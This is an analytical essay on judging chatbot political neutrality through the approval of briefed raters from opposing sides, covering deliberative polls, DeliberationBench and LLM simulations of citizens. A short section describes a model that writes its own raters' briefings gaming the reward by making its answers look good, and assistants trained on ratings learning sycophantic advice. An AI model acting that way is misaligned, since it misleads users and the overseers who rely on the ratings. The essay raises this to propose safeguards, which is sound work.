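Choosing at random which raters get the briefing removes much of the problem. The briefed raters are then the same sorts of people as the rest, so the developer doesn't have to claim that some people are better judges than others, only that a rating deserves more weight after the rater has read the evidence. Estlund doubts that reasonable people would ever generally accept a division of citizens into those who know and those who don't, but this procedure doesn't require one. It does require a briefing that both sides accept, and it works less well if many raters quit halfway through.

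Estlund is also writing about laws, which governments enforce. Nobody has to accept a chatbot's answer, so choosing how a chatbot answers probably needs less justification than making a law. It still needs some, because a popular chatbot's answer about the minimum wage may reach millions of people.

A developer has no good reason to discard the unbriefed ratings. They show how most readers will react to the answer, so deleting them removes the evidence that many users will dislike it. Estlund's objection succeeds against a developer who discards or hides these ratings, but it has much less force against one who publishes both sets and explains why the briefed ratings decided the matter.

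### Estimating what people would say

The objection is strongest when nobody reads a briefing. A researcher could use a statistical model, or a language model that imitates raters, to calculate how people would rate an answer if they were informed, even though those people never gave such a rating.

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) describes how a similar step has served to justify tyranny. People want to be their own masters, and they sometimes feel that their passions or ignorance stand in the way. Thinkers have therefore divided the person into a rational "real" self and an irrational everyday self. A ruler can then claim to know what people's real selves want, force them to do it, and insist that they are free because at some deeper level they have chosen it. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what people would choose if they were different with what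 they actually choose.

Presenting an estimate of informed approval as people's actual approval misrepresents them, though in a minor way. In the minimum wage example, opponents rated the answer 0.52, so a developer who announced the predicted score of 0.66 as their approval would be attributing to them a rating they never gave.

However, Berlin accepts some judgements about what people would want if they knew more. He thinks it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. The impersonation begins when someone adds that these people have already chosen the goal. A developer can avoid it by reporting both numbers and calling the higher one a prediction. Opponents can then dispute the prediction, and a researcher can test it by briefing some of them.

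Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a different problem, that there may be nothing to estimate. They discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

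Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would prefer if they reasoned perfectly, an approach called preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell, and that economists have given no account of how this inner agent reasons. It seems irrational for the mug's value to depend on how the experimenter describes the choice, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

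They also imagine a being called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in memory, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe tends to choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. Economists who purify preferences need SuperReasoner's chance of choosing the cream cake to be unaffected by where it stands on the counter. It isn't clear why it should be, since knowing everything about a cake does not settle how much to want it.

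Approval of a political answer could depend in the same way on whose case people hear first. We can't tell from a model that assumes perfect knowledge which order shows people's true approval, and the single precise number it produces may hide the problem.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that preference purification does not need to assume an inner rational agent or any hidden process of reasoning. It can rely on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes are consistent with one another. This may answer the psychological objection, but there can be more than one way to make a person's attitudes consistent. The students could settle on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between, and consistency alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

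Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers confused by complicated tariffs often fail to find the cheapest. The options can be ranked by price, whatever the customers' tastes. A rater who rejects an answer because they wrongly think its job figures are false makes the same kind of mistake. Estimates of informed approval are therefore easier to defend when ratings depend on facts someone can check.

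Estimates are also reasonable when nobody can ask the person concerned. Infante and colleagues discuss the case of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but the answers contradict one another. One proposal is that the doctor correct the answers for known psychological biases and act on the result. Whatever the merits of this proposal, the doctor can't ask the patient, whereas a developer can brief some raters at a modest cost and then ask them.

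Berlin's objection therefore rules out treating an estimate of a side's approval as the approval itself. An estimate can still be useful as a forecast, for example for deciding which issues most need a real test with a briefing.

### Giving everyone the informed answer

Cristina Lafont criticizes proposals to let small deliberating groups make decisions for everyone else. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, explains that these groups appeal to supporters of democracy because they seem to be both a mirror and a filter. Random selection makes the group resemble the public, and learning and discussion improve its opinions. But the more the filter changes people's opinions, the less the group resembles the public. Lafont considers it "usurpation" to claim that the participants still speak for the people. This claim is also harder to recognize as false than the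 same claim from a politician, because the participants began as a fair sample of ordinary citizens.

People outside the group also can't tell in advance whether its majority will take the side they would have taken. Someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty relief can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite, and a randomly sampled group contains people who would agree with each.

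*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) calls following such a majority blind deference. People defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. Even people with good reason to think the group is usually right may be deferring blindly, because a correct decision could conflict with their values. Agreeing to defer does not help either. Lafont compares people who do so to citizens who authorise a dictator and keep the right to change their minds later.

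The approval test partly answers this objection by reporting the two sides' ratings separately. By Lafont's definition, deference is not blind if people have some reason to think that those they follow share their interests, values and aims. An opponent of the minimum wage has such a reason on learning that briefed opponents gave an answer a score of 0.66. Following their judgment is more like taking advice from an organisation the person already supports than like deferring to a random sample. This works only if researchers group raters by their final positions.

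A side's views still only loosely match those of a particular user. A café owner worried about costs and someone who thinks each state should set its own minimum wage are on the same side, and the user might agree with the members of that side who rejected the answer.

Publishing the raters' reasons would help. Lafont points out that people can't make a decision their own just by knowing that it is probably correct. Someone might accept the editing of human embryos because they think it is harmless, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that utilitarianism is true, and each reason commits them to different views on other questions. Similarly, users have little to think about if they are told only that people on their side approved of an answer. If they are also told which studies changed those people's minds, they can examine the studies themselves.

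Lafont does support some uses of deliberating groups. If a group's considered opinion differs from the public's, a minority can use the result to challenge the majority and reopen the debate. The philosopher Philip Pettit has gone further and suggested a commission on criminal sentencing that would include ordinary citizens and prevent politicians from exploiting public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that only an informed public is safe from such manipulation, and that bypassing the public invites a backlash.

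On this view, AI should pass on to users what the informed raters learned. The answer with unwelcome evidence does this, whereas jurors in the courtroom example receive less information than they otherwise would. Giving relevant evidence to people who have asked about the minimum wage hardly interferes with them.

Informed raters might instead prefer an answer that leaves something out. Suppose the briefing taught them that a well-known study of job losses was badly designed, and they favoured an answer that did not mention it. Users would then be in the position of Goldman's jurors. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that anyone who interferes like this needs exceptional knowledge, because pieces of evidence interact in complicated ways. A user who never hears of the study might wrongly conclude that opponents have no research on their side, and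 then misjudge the next argument they read. Mentioning the study and explaining its flaws would be safer.

### Can users simply choose another answer?

A developer can reply that a chatbot doesn't coerce anyone. Berlin defines coercion as other people deliberately interfering with what someone could otherwise do, and a default answer doesn't stop users from asking for the best case against it or trying a different chatbot.

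A chatbot has to give some answer by default. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler make a similar argument about a cafeteria, where the manager has to put some food in the most prominent place and might as well choose something healthy. They call this a nudge, because it changes how options are presented without removing any. The argument shows that a developer can't avoid choosing a default, but not that informed approval is the right basis for the choice.

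The freedom to choose another answer does little for users who don't know that one exists. Sunstein thinks officials who nudge people should do so openly. A developer could meet the same standard by telling users how it chose the default and offering them the alternative that unbriefed raters preferred. This need not make the default ineffective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default influenced people's choices just as much when they knew that someone had chosen it because defaults usually influence choices. Critics may find this less reassuring, since it suggests that openness alone does little to make choices more independent.

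Defenders of informed approval can also point out that raw approval depends on other people's choices. The PARETO researchers chose the statement that raters judged, the question that divided them into sides, the proportion of conservatives and the eight answers. If a developer used their results to pick the bland answer, most users would again get an answer that a few thousand strangers had approved. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks raw approval simply reflects what users think. But informed approval involves nearly all the same choices, plus the choice of a briefing, and the briefing makes the raters less like the users.

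The objection allows a developer to use informed approval to choose a default answer, but it rules out telling users that they already approve of that answer, hiding how the developer chose it, or making other answers hard to get. A law that required every chatbot to give the informed answer would need a much stronger defence, because users could no longer switch to a chatbot that answered differently.

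### Do people who took no part accept the result?

If most users were content to rely on informed raters, the lack of consent would matter less. Researchers have not asked users about this directly, but people have given their views on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and make recommendations.

Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien of people who had not taken part in such an assembly. Respondents were more likely to accept its outcome if they thought the members were like them, even after the researchers controlled for whether respondents liked the outcome. They wanted not just ordinary citizens but enough members who resembled them in whatever way mattered for the issue, as well as people from the opposing camp.

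This is encouraging for the approval test, which includes both sides. But the survey can't show that resemblance caused the acceptance, because people who trust others more may be more likely both to see them as similar and to accept their decisions. Lafont also objects that the general question about whether members were "like them" didn't specify in what respect.

Asking a group for its opinion and then ignoring that opinion could do harm. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, note that earlier research on whether such groups make decisions seem more legitimate had not considered what happens when governments reject their recommendations. A developer who publicised its use of informed raters and then released a different answer from the one they approved would run the same risk.

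Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review is a closer model for a chatbot because it only gives advice. A small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement about it for the official voters' pamphlet. Voters can disagree with the statement or ignore it.

Lafont would still worry about people who follow such advice without reading the reasons. In one of her examples, a recommendation wins 80 percent of the vote instead of 65 because people with no opinion vote for whatever the group recommended. Its opponents then face what looks like overwhelming public support. Similarly, if users liked a chatbot's answer because it was labeled as approved by their side, its raw approval would rise, and the developer might take the rise as independent confirmation that the answer was fair.

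In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, James Fishkin and colleagues suggest involving the people who were left out, either by using media coverage to spread a deliberating group's arguments or by letting the wider public deliberate too, in small online groups with an automated moderator. They expect the second to work better, because hearing about other people's deliberations may have little effect on polarised issues and sometimes backfires. A developer could at least offer every user the briefing that the raters read. Few would probably open it, but the evidence would no longer be reserved for a select group.

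### What people think of AI guided by reflection

Some evidence comes from a survey, published in March 2023, in which Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn and a colleague asked 1,000 Americans whose values should guide AI systems that are smarter than people and act as assistants, government advisers or robots. The most popular option was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and do what it believed would be best for society. The next two, about equally popular, were to ask a wide range of people what they prefer and to do what the AI believed its users would do if they had a very long time to think. Following the users' existing values was less popular, and following the company's instructions was the least popular.

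Respondents therefore did not seem insulted by a guess about their considered opinions. On average, they liked it about as much as asking people directly, even though it is the kind of estimate that worries Berlin. However, they were judging a general principle, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. Someone who likes the principle may feel differently about a chatbot that tells them what they would think about abortion if they had thought about it for longer.

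Two related surveys from 2022 suggest that such procedures are popular because people expect the results to support their existing views. The surveys covered seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, long reflection and debates between well-meaning experts. On average, participants expected each one to lead to the opinion they already held.

Their support did not depend entirely on this expectation. Participants who were told to assume that a procedure had reached the opposite of their own view on abortion still tended to agree that it would lead to good policy, except when the procedure was agreement among friends and family. Participants were less willing to trust the procedures when intelligent, benevolent AIs replaced the people making the decisions. This is a reason to prefer real briefed raters to a language model that imitates them.

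People may be less tolerant when decisions are real than when they are imaginary. Dworkin describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum on whether people approve of nudges. People on the left supported a nudge when the example served a liberal goal and opposed it when the example served a conservative one, while people on the right did the reverse. Opponents of the minimum wage might likewise call informed approval paternalistic when it favours an answer with evidence against their view, and sensible when the evidence supports them. To find out whether people accept the procedure itself, a developer would have to ask them before revealing which answer won.

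## Who supplies the balanced information, and can an AI do it?

Informed approval depends on a balanced briefing, but people can disagree about whether a briefing is balanced just as they disagree about whether an answer is neutral. Supporters of a $15 minimum wage may think a briefing dwells on job losses, while opponents think it plays them down. A researcher could ask both sides to rate the briefing. If those raters know little about the issue, informed approval then depends on uninformed approval. If the researcher briefs them first, someone has to check that earlier briefing for balance too, which raises the same problem.

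Philosophers call this kind of problem a regress. Anyone who writes a briefing has to end it by trusting a person or a procedure without a further test.

### How Deliberative Polls stop the regress

Organisers of Deliberative Polls mostly rely on committees whose members disagree with each other to keep the information balanced. For America in One Room, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee vetted the competing arguments in the Deliberative Democracy Lab's briefing booklet.

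The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes two further checks. Organisers publish the briefing, so outsiders can object to it, and participants question experts who disagree with each other. If a booklet on the minimum wage ignored small towns, a participant could ask about them. One expert could also bring up a study that the booklet left out, and another could dispute it, but neither check catches an omission that nobody notices.

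A committee can be lopsided too. American law requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", but *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020) points out that we know little about whether they are. The article looks for evidence in the campaign contributions of more than a thousand randomly selected members. Donations would be a crude measure of balance for a briefing on one issue, since an economist who gives to Democrats may still oppose a $15 minimum wage. Asking committee members the same canonical question as the raters would be better.

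Organisers also say, in answers published by the Stanford Woods Institute, that participants rate the briefings and the experts very highly. But these ratings are weak evidence of balance, because participants may not know what the organisers left out.

### Letting the sides decide

A researcher could do without a committee by letting each side choose the evidence for its own case. Resnick and colleagues did something similar when they gave raters the links most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. For the minimum wage, supporters and opponents could each fill two pages. The researcher would only have to enforce equal length and randomize the order, and these rules are easier to agree on than the best case for each side.

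Someone still has to choose the evidence for each side. A popular vote favours the best-known evidence, which may not be the strongest. Professional advocates know the evidence better but have a reason to exaggerate it, so each side would need space to reply to the other. Even then, both might leave out evidence that helps neither. For example, if a study found that a $15 minimum wage would change little in cities where most employers already pay more, supporters and opponents could both prefer not to mention it.

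Another way is to use a briefing only if both sides approve of it, without briefing them first. This brings back the weakness the briefing was meant to fix, because people who haven't been briefed would be judging the briefing itself. In the earlier example, opponents of the raise gave the answer with unwelcome evidence only 0.52 before reading the briefing. They would probably also mark down a briefing that contained the same evidence, and prefer a bland one that taught them little.

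The researcher could try to improve a bland briefing by asking readers what seems unfair, revising it, and repeating this with new readers until nobody objects. The resulting briefing might still be unbalanced, because readers who have never heard of a study won't complain that it is missing.

A more promising approach is to seek approval from people on each side who already know the subject. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, which surveys people after briefing them online, has experts on different sides check that its briefings are accurate, balanced and use the strongest arguments. Its partner organisation, Voice of the People, describes these reviewers as proponents and opponents of the proposals. The regress can stop with them because their knowledge doesn't come from the researcher's briefing.

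Experts on opposing sides might never approve the same text. In the Beirut study, the partisans who thought they knew most also saw the most bias against their side. To reduce that risk, a researcher could let reviewers correct factual errors and rewrite their own side's arguments, but not delete the other side's.

If the reviewers still disagree, the researcher can test whether the disagreement matters by giving half the raters the briefing that supporters prefer and the other half the one that opponents prefer. In the minimum wage example, the answer with unwelcome evidence won once the ratings had moved about 73 percent of the way from their raw to their informed values. If one briefing moved the ratings all the way and the other moved them 80 percent of the way, that answer would win with both. If the second briefing moved them only halfway, the two briefings would produce different winners,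 and the researcher would have to report that the neutral answer depends on the briefing.

### What people learn from chatbots

An AI could write briefings far more cheaply than a committee can, and people already use chatbots to inform themselves. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people after Britain's 2024 election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

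The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to look into two of four issues, such as immigration and climate change. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements before and after their research. The research made their beliefs more accurate, by nearly the same amount with chatbots as with search engines. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. Taylor and Richey report a similar result in *AI chatbots and political learning*, based on two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety.

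A good search engine may still be an unbalanced source. Luettgau and colleagues' participants agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones after doing research, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The facts on these four issues may have favoured progressive views, or the chatbots and websites may both have leaned progressive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no group that read a briefing approved by both sides.

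In another experiment with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic made no measurable difference to what participants came to believe. This result is reassuring but may not hold for other models or subjects. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports that in experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland, short conversations sometimes shifted preferences by 10 percentage points.

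Unlike a briefing, a conversation also varies from person to person. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same kind of chat. The two will behave differently, so the chatbot will tell them different things. In an approval test, the same chatbot could give supporters and opponents of the minimum wage different facts, and researchers could not tell whether the two groups' ratings differed because of their views or because of what they had heard. A fixed text written by an AI would avoid this problem, and reviewers could check it in advance.

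### DeliberationBench

DeliberationBench, by Hewitt and colleagues, compares a chatbot's influence on opinion with that of Deliberative Polls, which are designed to be balanced. It covers 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The idea is that people who disagree about where opinion on a wealth tax should go may still agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way to change it. If conversations with an AI move opinion as the polls did, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is acceptable.

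The 4,088 participants, all in the United States, rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models and then rated the proposals again. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and one each from Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The researchers assigned three quarters of the participants to discuss their topic and the rest to talk about travel. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average. In those discussions, the models' only instruction was to keep their names and makers secret, so the results reflect how the models behave by default.

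Opinion changes after the conversations tended to follow those in the polls, both on the America in One Room proposals (*p* = 0.02) and on the Meta forum proposals (*p* = 0.01). If there were no real association, results at least this strong would occur about 2 percent and 1 percent of the time. The travel group showed no significant association with either set (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26), so chatting with an AI or answering the questions twice does not alone explain the result.

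The conversations did not bring the parties together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but after the conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Individual opinions also became more spread out. Their standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on Meta's, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The evidence that the conversations increased the spread is weaker, because the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

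Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have flattered people more than political opponents would have, but they did not test this. The absence of opponents could be enough to explain why the chatbots failed to bring the parties together. Participants in the Tanzanian experiment who only watched a documentary kept their opinions, so a printed briefing might not have narrowed the gap between the parties either. The chatbots' failure matters less for a test based on informed approval than for one based on deliberated approval.

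The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. How much people enjoy a conversation is therefore a poor predictor of how it influences their opinions.

DeliberationBench still faces the regress, because it assumes the polls' own briefings are balanced. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose briefing materials from a "view from nowhere". They add that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, that all their data are American, and that poll results go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the 2019 poll.

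Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. Training might teach a chatbot to produce the same changes of opinion as a poll by other means, such as persuading people with invented facts. It would also penalise a chatbot whose results differed from a poll's because it informed people better. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model.

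### Can language models replace the people?

Studies from 2026 suggest that models are bad at predicting how people would respond to a briefing. If models could do this well, a researcher could test hundreds of versions of a briefing without recruiting anyone.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave language models the age, party, income and other characteristics of the people at America in One Room. The models answered questions as those people, with and without the event's briefing materials. The table shows the average change on five questions about the other party, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. A positive change means more hostility.

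| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

GPT-5.1's imitations became more hostile when the real people became less so, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the other models' imitations changed five to seven times as much as the people did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the real participants also spent a weekend talking to opponents and experts. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1's and Gemini's imitations, which is more than it fell in the real participants after the whole event.

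Newer models have similar trouble. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, including two versions of GPT-6, against a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated citizens from the records of actual respondents. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57 to 59 percent after they received information, and stayed there after a three-day session. Among the simulated citizens, initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model, and with all six models a majority ended up in favor of stopping construction.

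The simulated discussions had little effect on the outcome, though they looked lively. When Jang and colleagues prevented the simulated citizens from seeing one another's arguments, the final results differed by at most 9 percentage points. The simulations also made people with similar backgrounds answer too much alike. In a separate test based on a national survey, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real people. An approval test run on such simulations could miss most of the disagreement within a side.

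These failures are easy to overlook when an AI is polite. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports on 1,320 discussions in groups of five AI agents, which scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, compared with 2.98 for human discussions. Yet the agents' opinions were only about a third as varied as those in human groups, and they drifted slightly apart during discussion, while people's moved closer. Giving the agents viewpoints taken from real participants made their opinions more varied than people's, but the agents still didn't deliberate like people.

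None of these studies asked models to predict whether people would approve of an AI's answer, which might be easier than predicting their opinions on policy. Until someone shows that it is, researchers can't treat a briefing as approved by both sides just because simulated supporters and opponents approve of it. Wali and Tayyab recommend first running a small poll with real people and checking the simulation against it. Researchers could do the same with approval ratings.

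Models may be more useful for collecting arguments. Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens gave varied reasons for both sides, though nobody has checked whether these cover the reasons real people would give. Flechtner distinguishes using AI as a tool, where people decide what counts as a good reason, from treating its output as reasoning that counts in its own right. If a model drafts a briefing and experts on both sides correct it, the model is a tool in this sense.

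### When a model informs its own raters

A developer might have the same model write both the answer and the briefing. Suppose the model overlooks, in both texts, a study showing that a higher minimum wage led employers to cut workers' hours. Raters who read the briefing then approve the answer without noticing the gap. The developer records this as informed approval, although the raters know no more about the effect on hours than they did before the briefing.

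The effect on the score could be large. Suppose 10 percent of opponents already know about the study, and each rates the answer 0.30 lower for leaving it out. The average falls by only 0.03. If an independent briefing described the study and 80 percent of opponents then lowered their ratings by the same amount, the average would fall by 0.24. Using the model's own briefing would therefore understate the drop by 0.21, more than enough to change which answer wins.

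Training could make this worse. If a model briefs the raters who judge its answers, and the developer rewards it for their approval, it can earn the reward by writing better answers or by writing briefings that make its answers look good. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Nobody has tested this with political answers, but shopping assistants trained on their customers' immediate ratings learned to give advice that pleased people but served them badly.

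In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) imagine a more hopeful loop, in which better AI improves public deliberation and deliberation then guides AI better. Whether the loop works this way may depend on whether anyone outside it can correct the model's mistakes. Having another company's model write the briefing would help, but perhaps not much, since the six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in similar ways and may share blind spots.

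Some safeguards are easy to add. The developer can fix the text of the briefing before the model writes any answers, give every rater the same text, publish it, and never use the ratings to train the AI that wrote it. Experts from each side can correct the text using their own knowledge of the research, not the model's summary of it. To check the result, the developer can give a random share of raters a briefing written entirely by people. If those raters prefer a different answer, the developer should review the AI's briefing.

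The pairs of answers suggested for the PARETO experiment could also test the briefing. The two answers in each pair are identical except that one leaves out an important finding. Experts on each side would name the finding they would most object to leaving out. If briefed raters scored both versions the same, either they didn't learn about the finding from the briefing or they don't think an answer needs to include it.

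## Which approval should developers and governments use?

OpenAI and Anthropic test their chatbots for political bias, and the United States government requires the chatbots it buys to be neutral. None of them relies on ratings from people on opposing sides.

### Who judges neutrality now

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. Its GPT-5 model scores each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI checked these scores against example answers it had created itself, and mentions no raters from the public.

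Using the same method, OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. But that estimate covers all responses, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so we can't tell much from it about how often the political responses are biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also uses a model as the judge. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic from two opposing perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored whether the chatbot had given both requests equally deep and helpful answers. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support", but the test doesn't ask people on that side, which would be the direct way to check.

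Sonnet and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. But graders that agree can share a mistake. And if the people disagreed because they held different political views, an approval test is meant to measure that disagreement. GPT-5 also sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful but didn't do what the user asked, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. A user on the neglected side would probably have noticed.

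People and models may also rank chatbots differently. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 Maverick scored 66 percent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. In PARETO, each side approved of Llama's default answers almost as much as GPT's. This comparison is rough, because PARETO used a later version of GPT and asked the models only questions, while Anthropic also asked for essays and stories. Researchers could make a better comparison by asking partisans to rate answers to the same pairs of prompts that Anthropic used. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, although Stray and colleagues call the company tests proprietary.

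Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The campaign's main legal instrument is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers have followed the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its instructions to the model. The order does not specify a test for neutrality or who should rate the models.

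In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary, user guides and a way to send feedback. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts. Agency officials are therefore the judges, and they rely mostly on the vendor's documents. Agency staff can report biased answers, but those reports come from whoever chooses to complain and don't represent the two sides. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

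Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

An approval test could conflict with the order. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. PARETO treats DEI as a contested issue and counts its supporters as much as its opponents. An official could therefore object to an answer on DEI that both sides had rated equally. OMB dropped the example when it restated the principle, but the memo still implements the order.

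OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The Spec now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, and may offer that information, but it should not treat a prediction that the user would change their mind as if they had already done so. The passage concerns how a model should treat one user, but applied to testing neutrality, it counts against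 using raw approval alone and also against replacing it with an estimate of informed approval.

### One question, five designs

A developer who wants to ask people instead of a model has at least five options. In the minimum wage example, which uses invented scores, a briefing lowered opponents' approval of the bland answer from 0.68 to 0.60 and raised their approval of the informative answer, which includes evidence they dislike, from 0.52 to 0.66. With these scores, the options could lead to different answers.

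| Design | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Raw approval alone | The bland answer | The two sides' raw scores are closest |
| Informed approval alone | The informative answer | Both sides prefer it after the briefing |
| Both, with the gap published | The informative answer, rewritten to explain its evidence | Opponents' low raw score reveals a problem that the briefing had solved |
| Rules set by deliberation, answers rated raw | The bland answer plus the figures that the rules require | It follows the rules and annoys few people |
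| Panel of opposing experts | The informative answer with a warning about its evidence | Experts know the limits of the research |

A developer who measures both kinds of approval can see that opponents' approval of the informative answer is 0.14 lower without a briefing. The developer could then move part of the briefing into the answer by explaining who did the research, how they counted jobs and how economists on the other side respond. Suppose the new version scores 0.63 with opponents and 0.70 with supporters before a briefing, and 0.67 and 0.70 after it. It would now win on informed approval, because the gap between the sides is 0.03, compared with 0.05 for the original. A developer who measured only informed approval would have seen the original's scores of 0.66 and 0.71 and had little reason to rewrite it.

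Suppose that, under the fourth design, a random sample of citizens deliberates for a weekend and decides that answers about economic policy must include a sourced estimate of the effect on jobs. Such a rule is plausible, since support for strict sourcing grew at Meta's 2023 forum. The bland answer would fail this rule without such an estimate. But the people who then rate the answers have read no briefing, so the developer gets the best scores by adding the least upsetting estimate that satisfies the rule. A rule that only required a source for every factual claim would be even weaker, because an answer with no factual claims would pass.

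The company Forum AI proposes a version of the fifth design in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. Andrew Hall, who wrote the article, advises the company and co-wrote the study of perceived slant. Forum AI has recruited experts from both parties with careers in intelligence, journalism, research and foreign policy, and trains language models to judge answers as these experts would. Hall wants the models to reward an answer for presenting the strongest case for each side of a real dispute, and for being decisive when the evidence clearly supports one side. The article reports no results.

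Experts might raise an objection to the informative answer that briefed raters would miss. If the earlier increases were much smaller than a jump to $15, they are weak evidence about what such a jump would do, and the answer should mention this. However, Forum AI's team seems better suited to questions about wars than to this one, because a panel for this question would need to include labour economists who disagree with each other.

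### What each design is good for

Raw approval is the most direct measure of whether people who haven't studied an issue will accept an answer. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could make their models more broadly trusted by measuring users' perceptions and adjusting to them. Hall also supports using expert judges, and the two positions are compatible if companies use perceptions to measure trust and experts to measure accuracy.

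Informed approval and expert panels are better at catching errors and omissions. Experts will catch more of them, but they can't show whether ordinary opponents of the raise would feel fairly represented, even once those opponents had learned the facts. Deliberated rules can prevent errors that people foresee, such as missing sources, but not a misleading selection of well-sourced studies.

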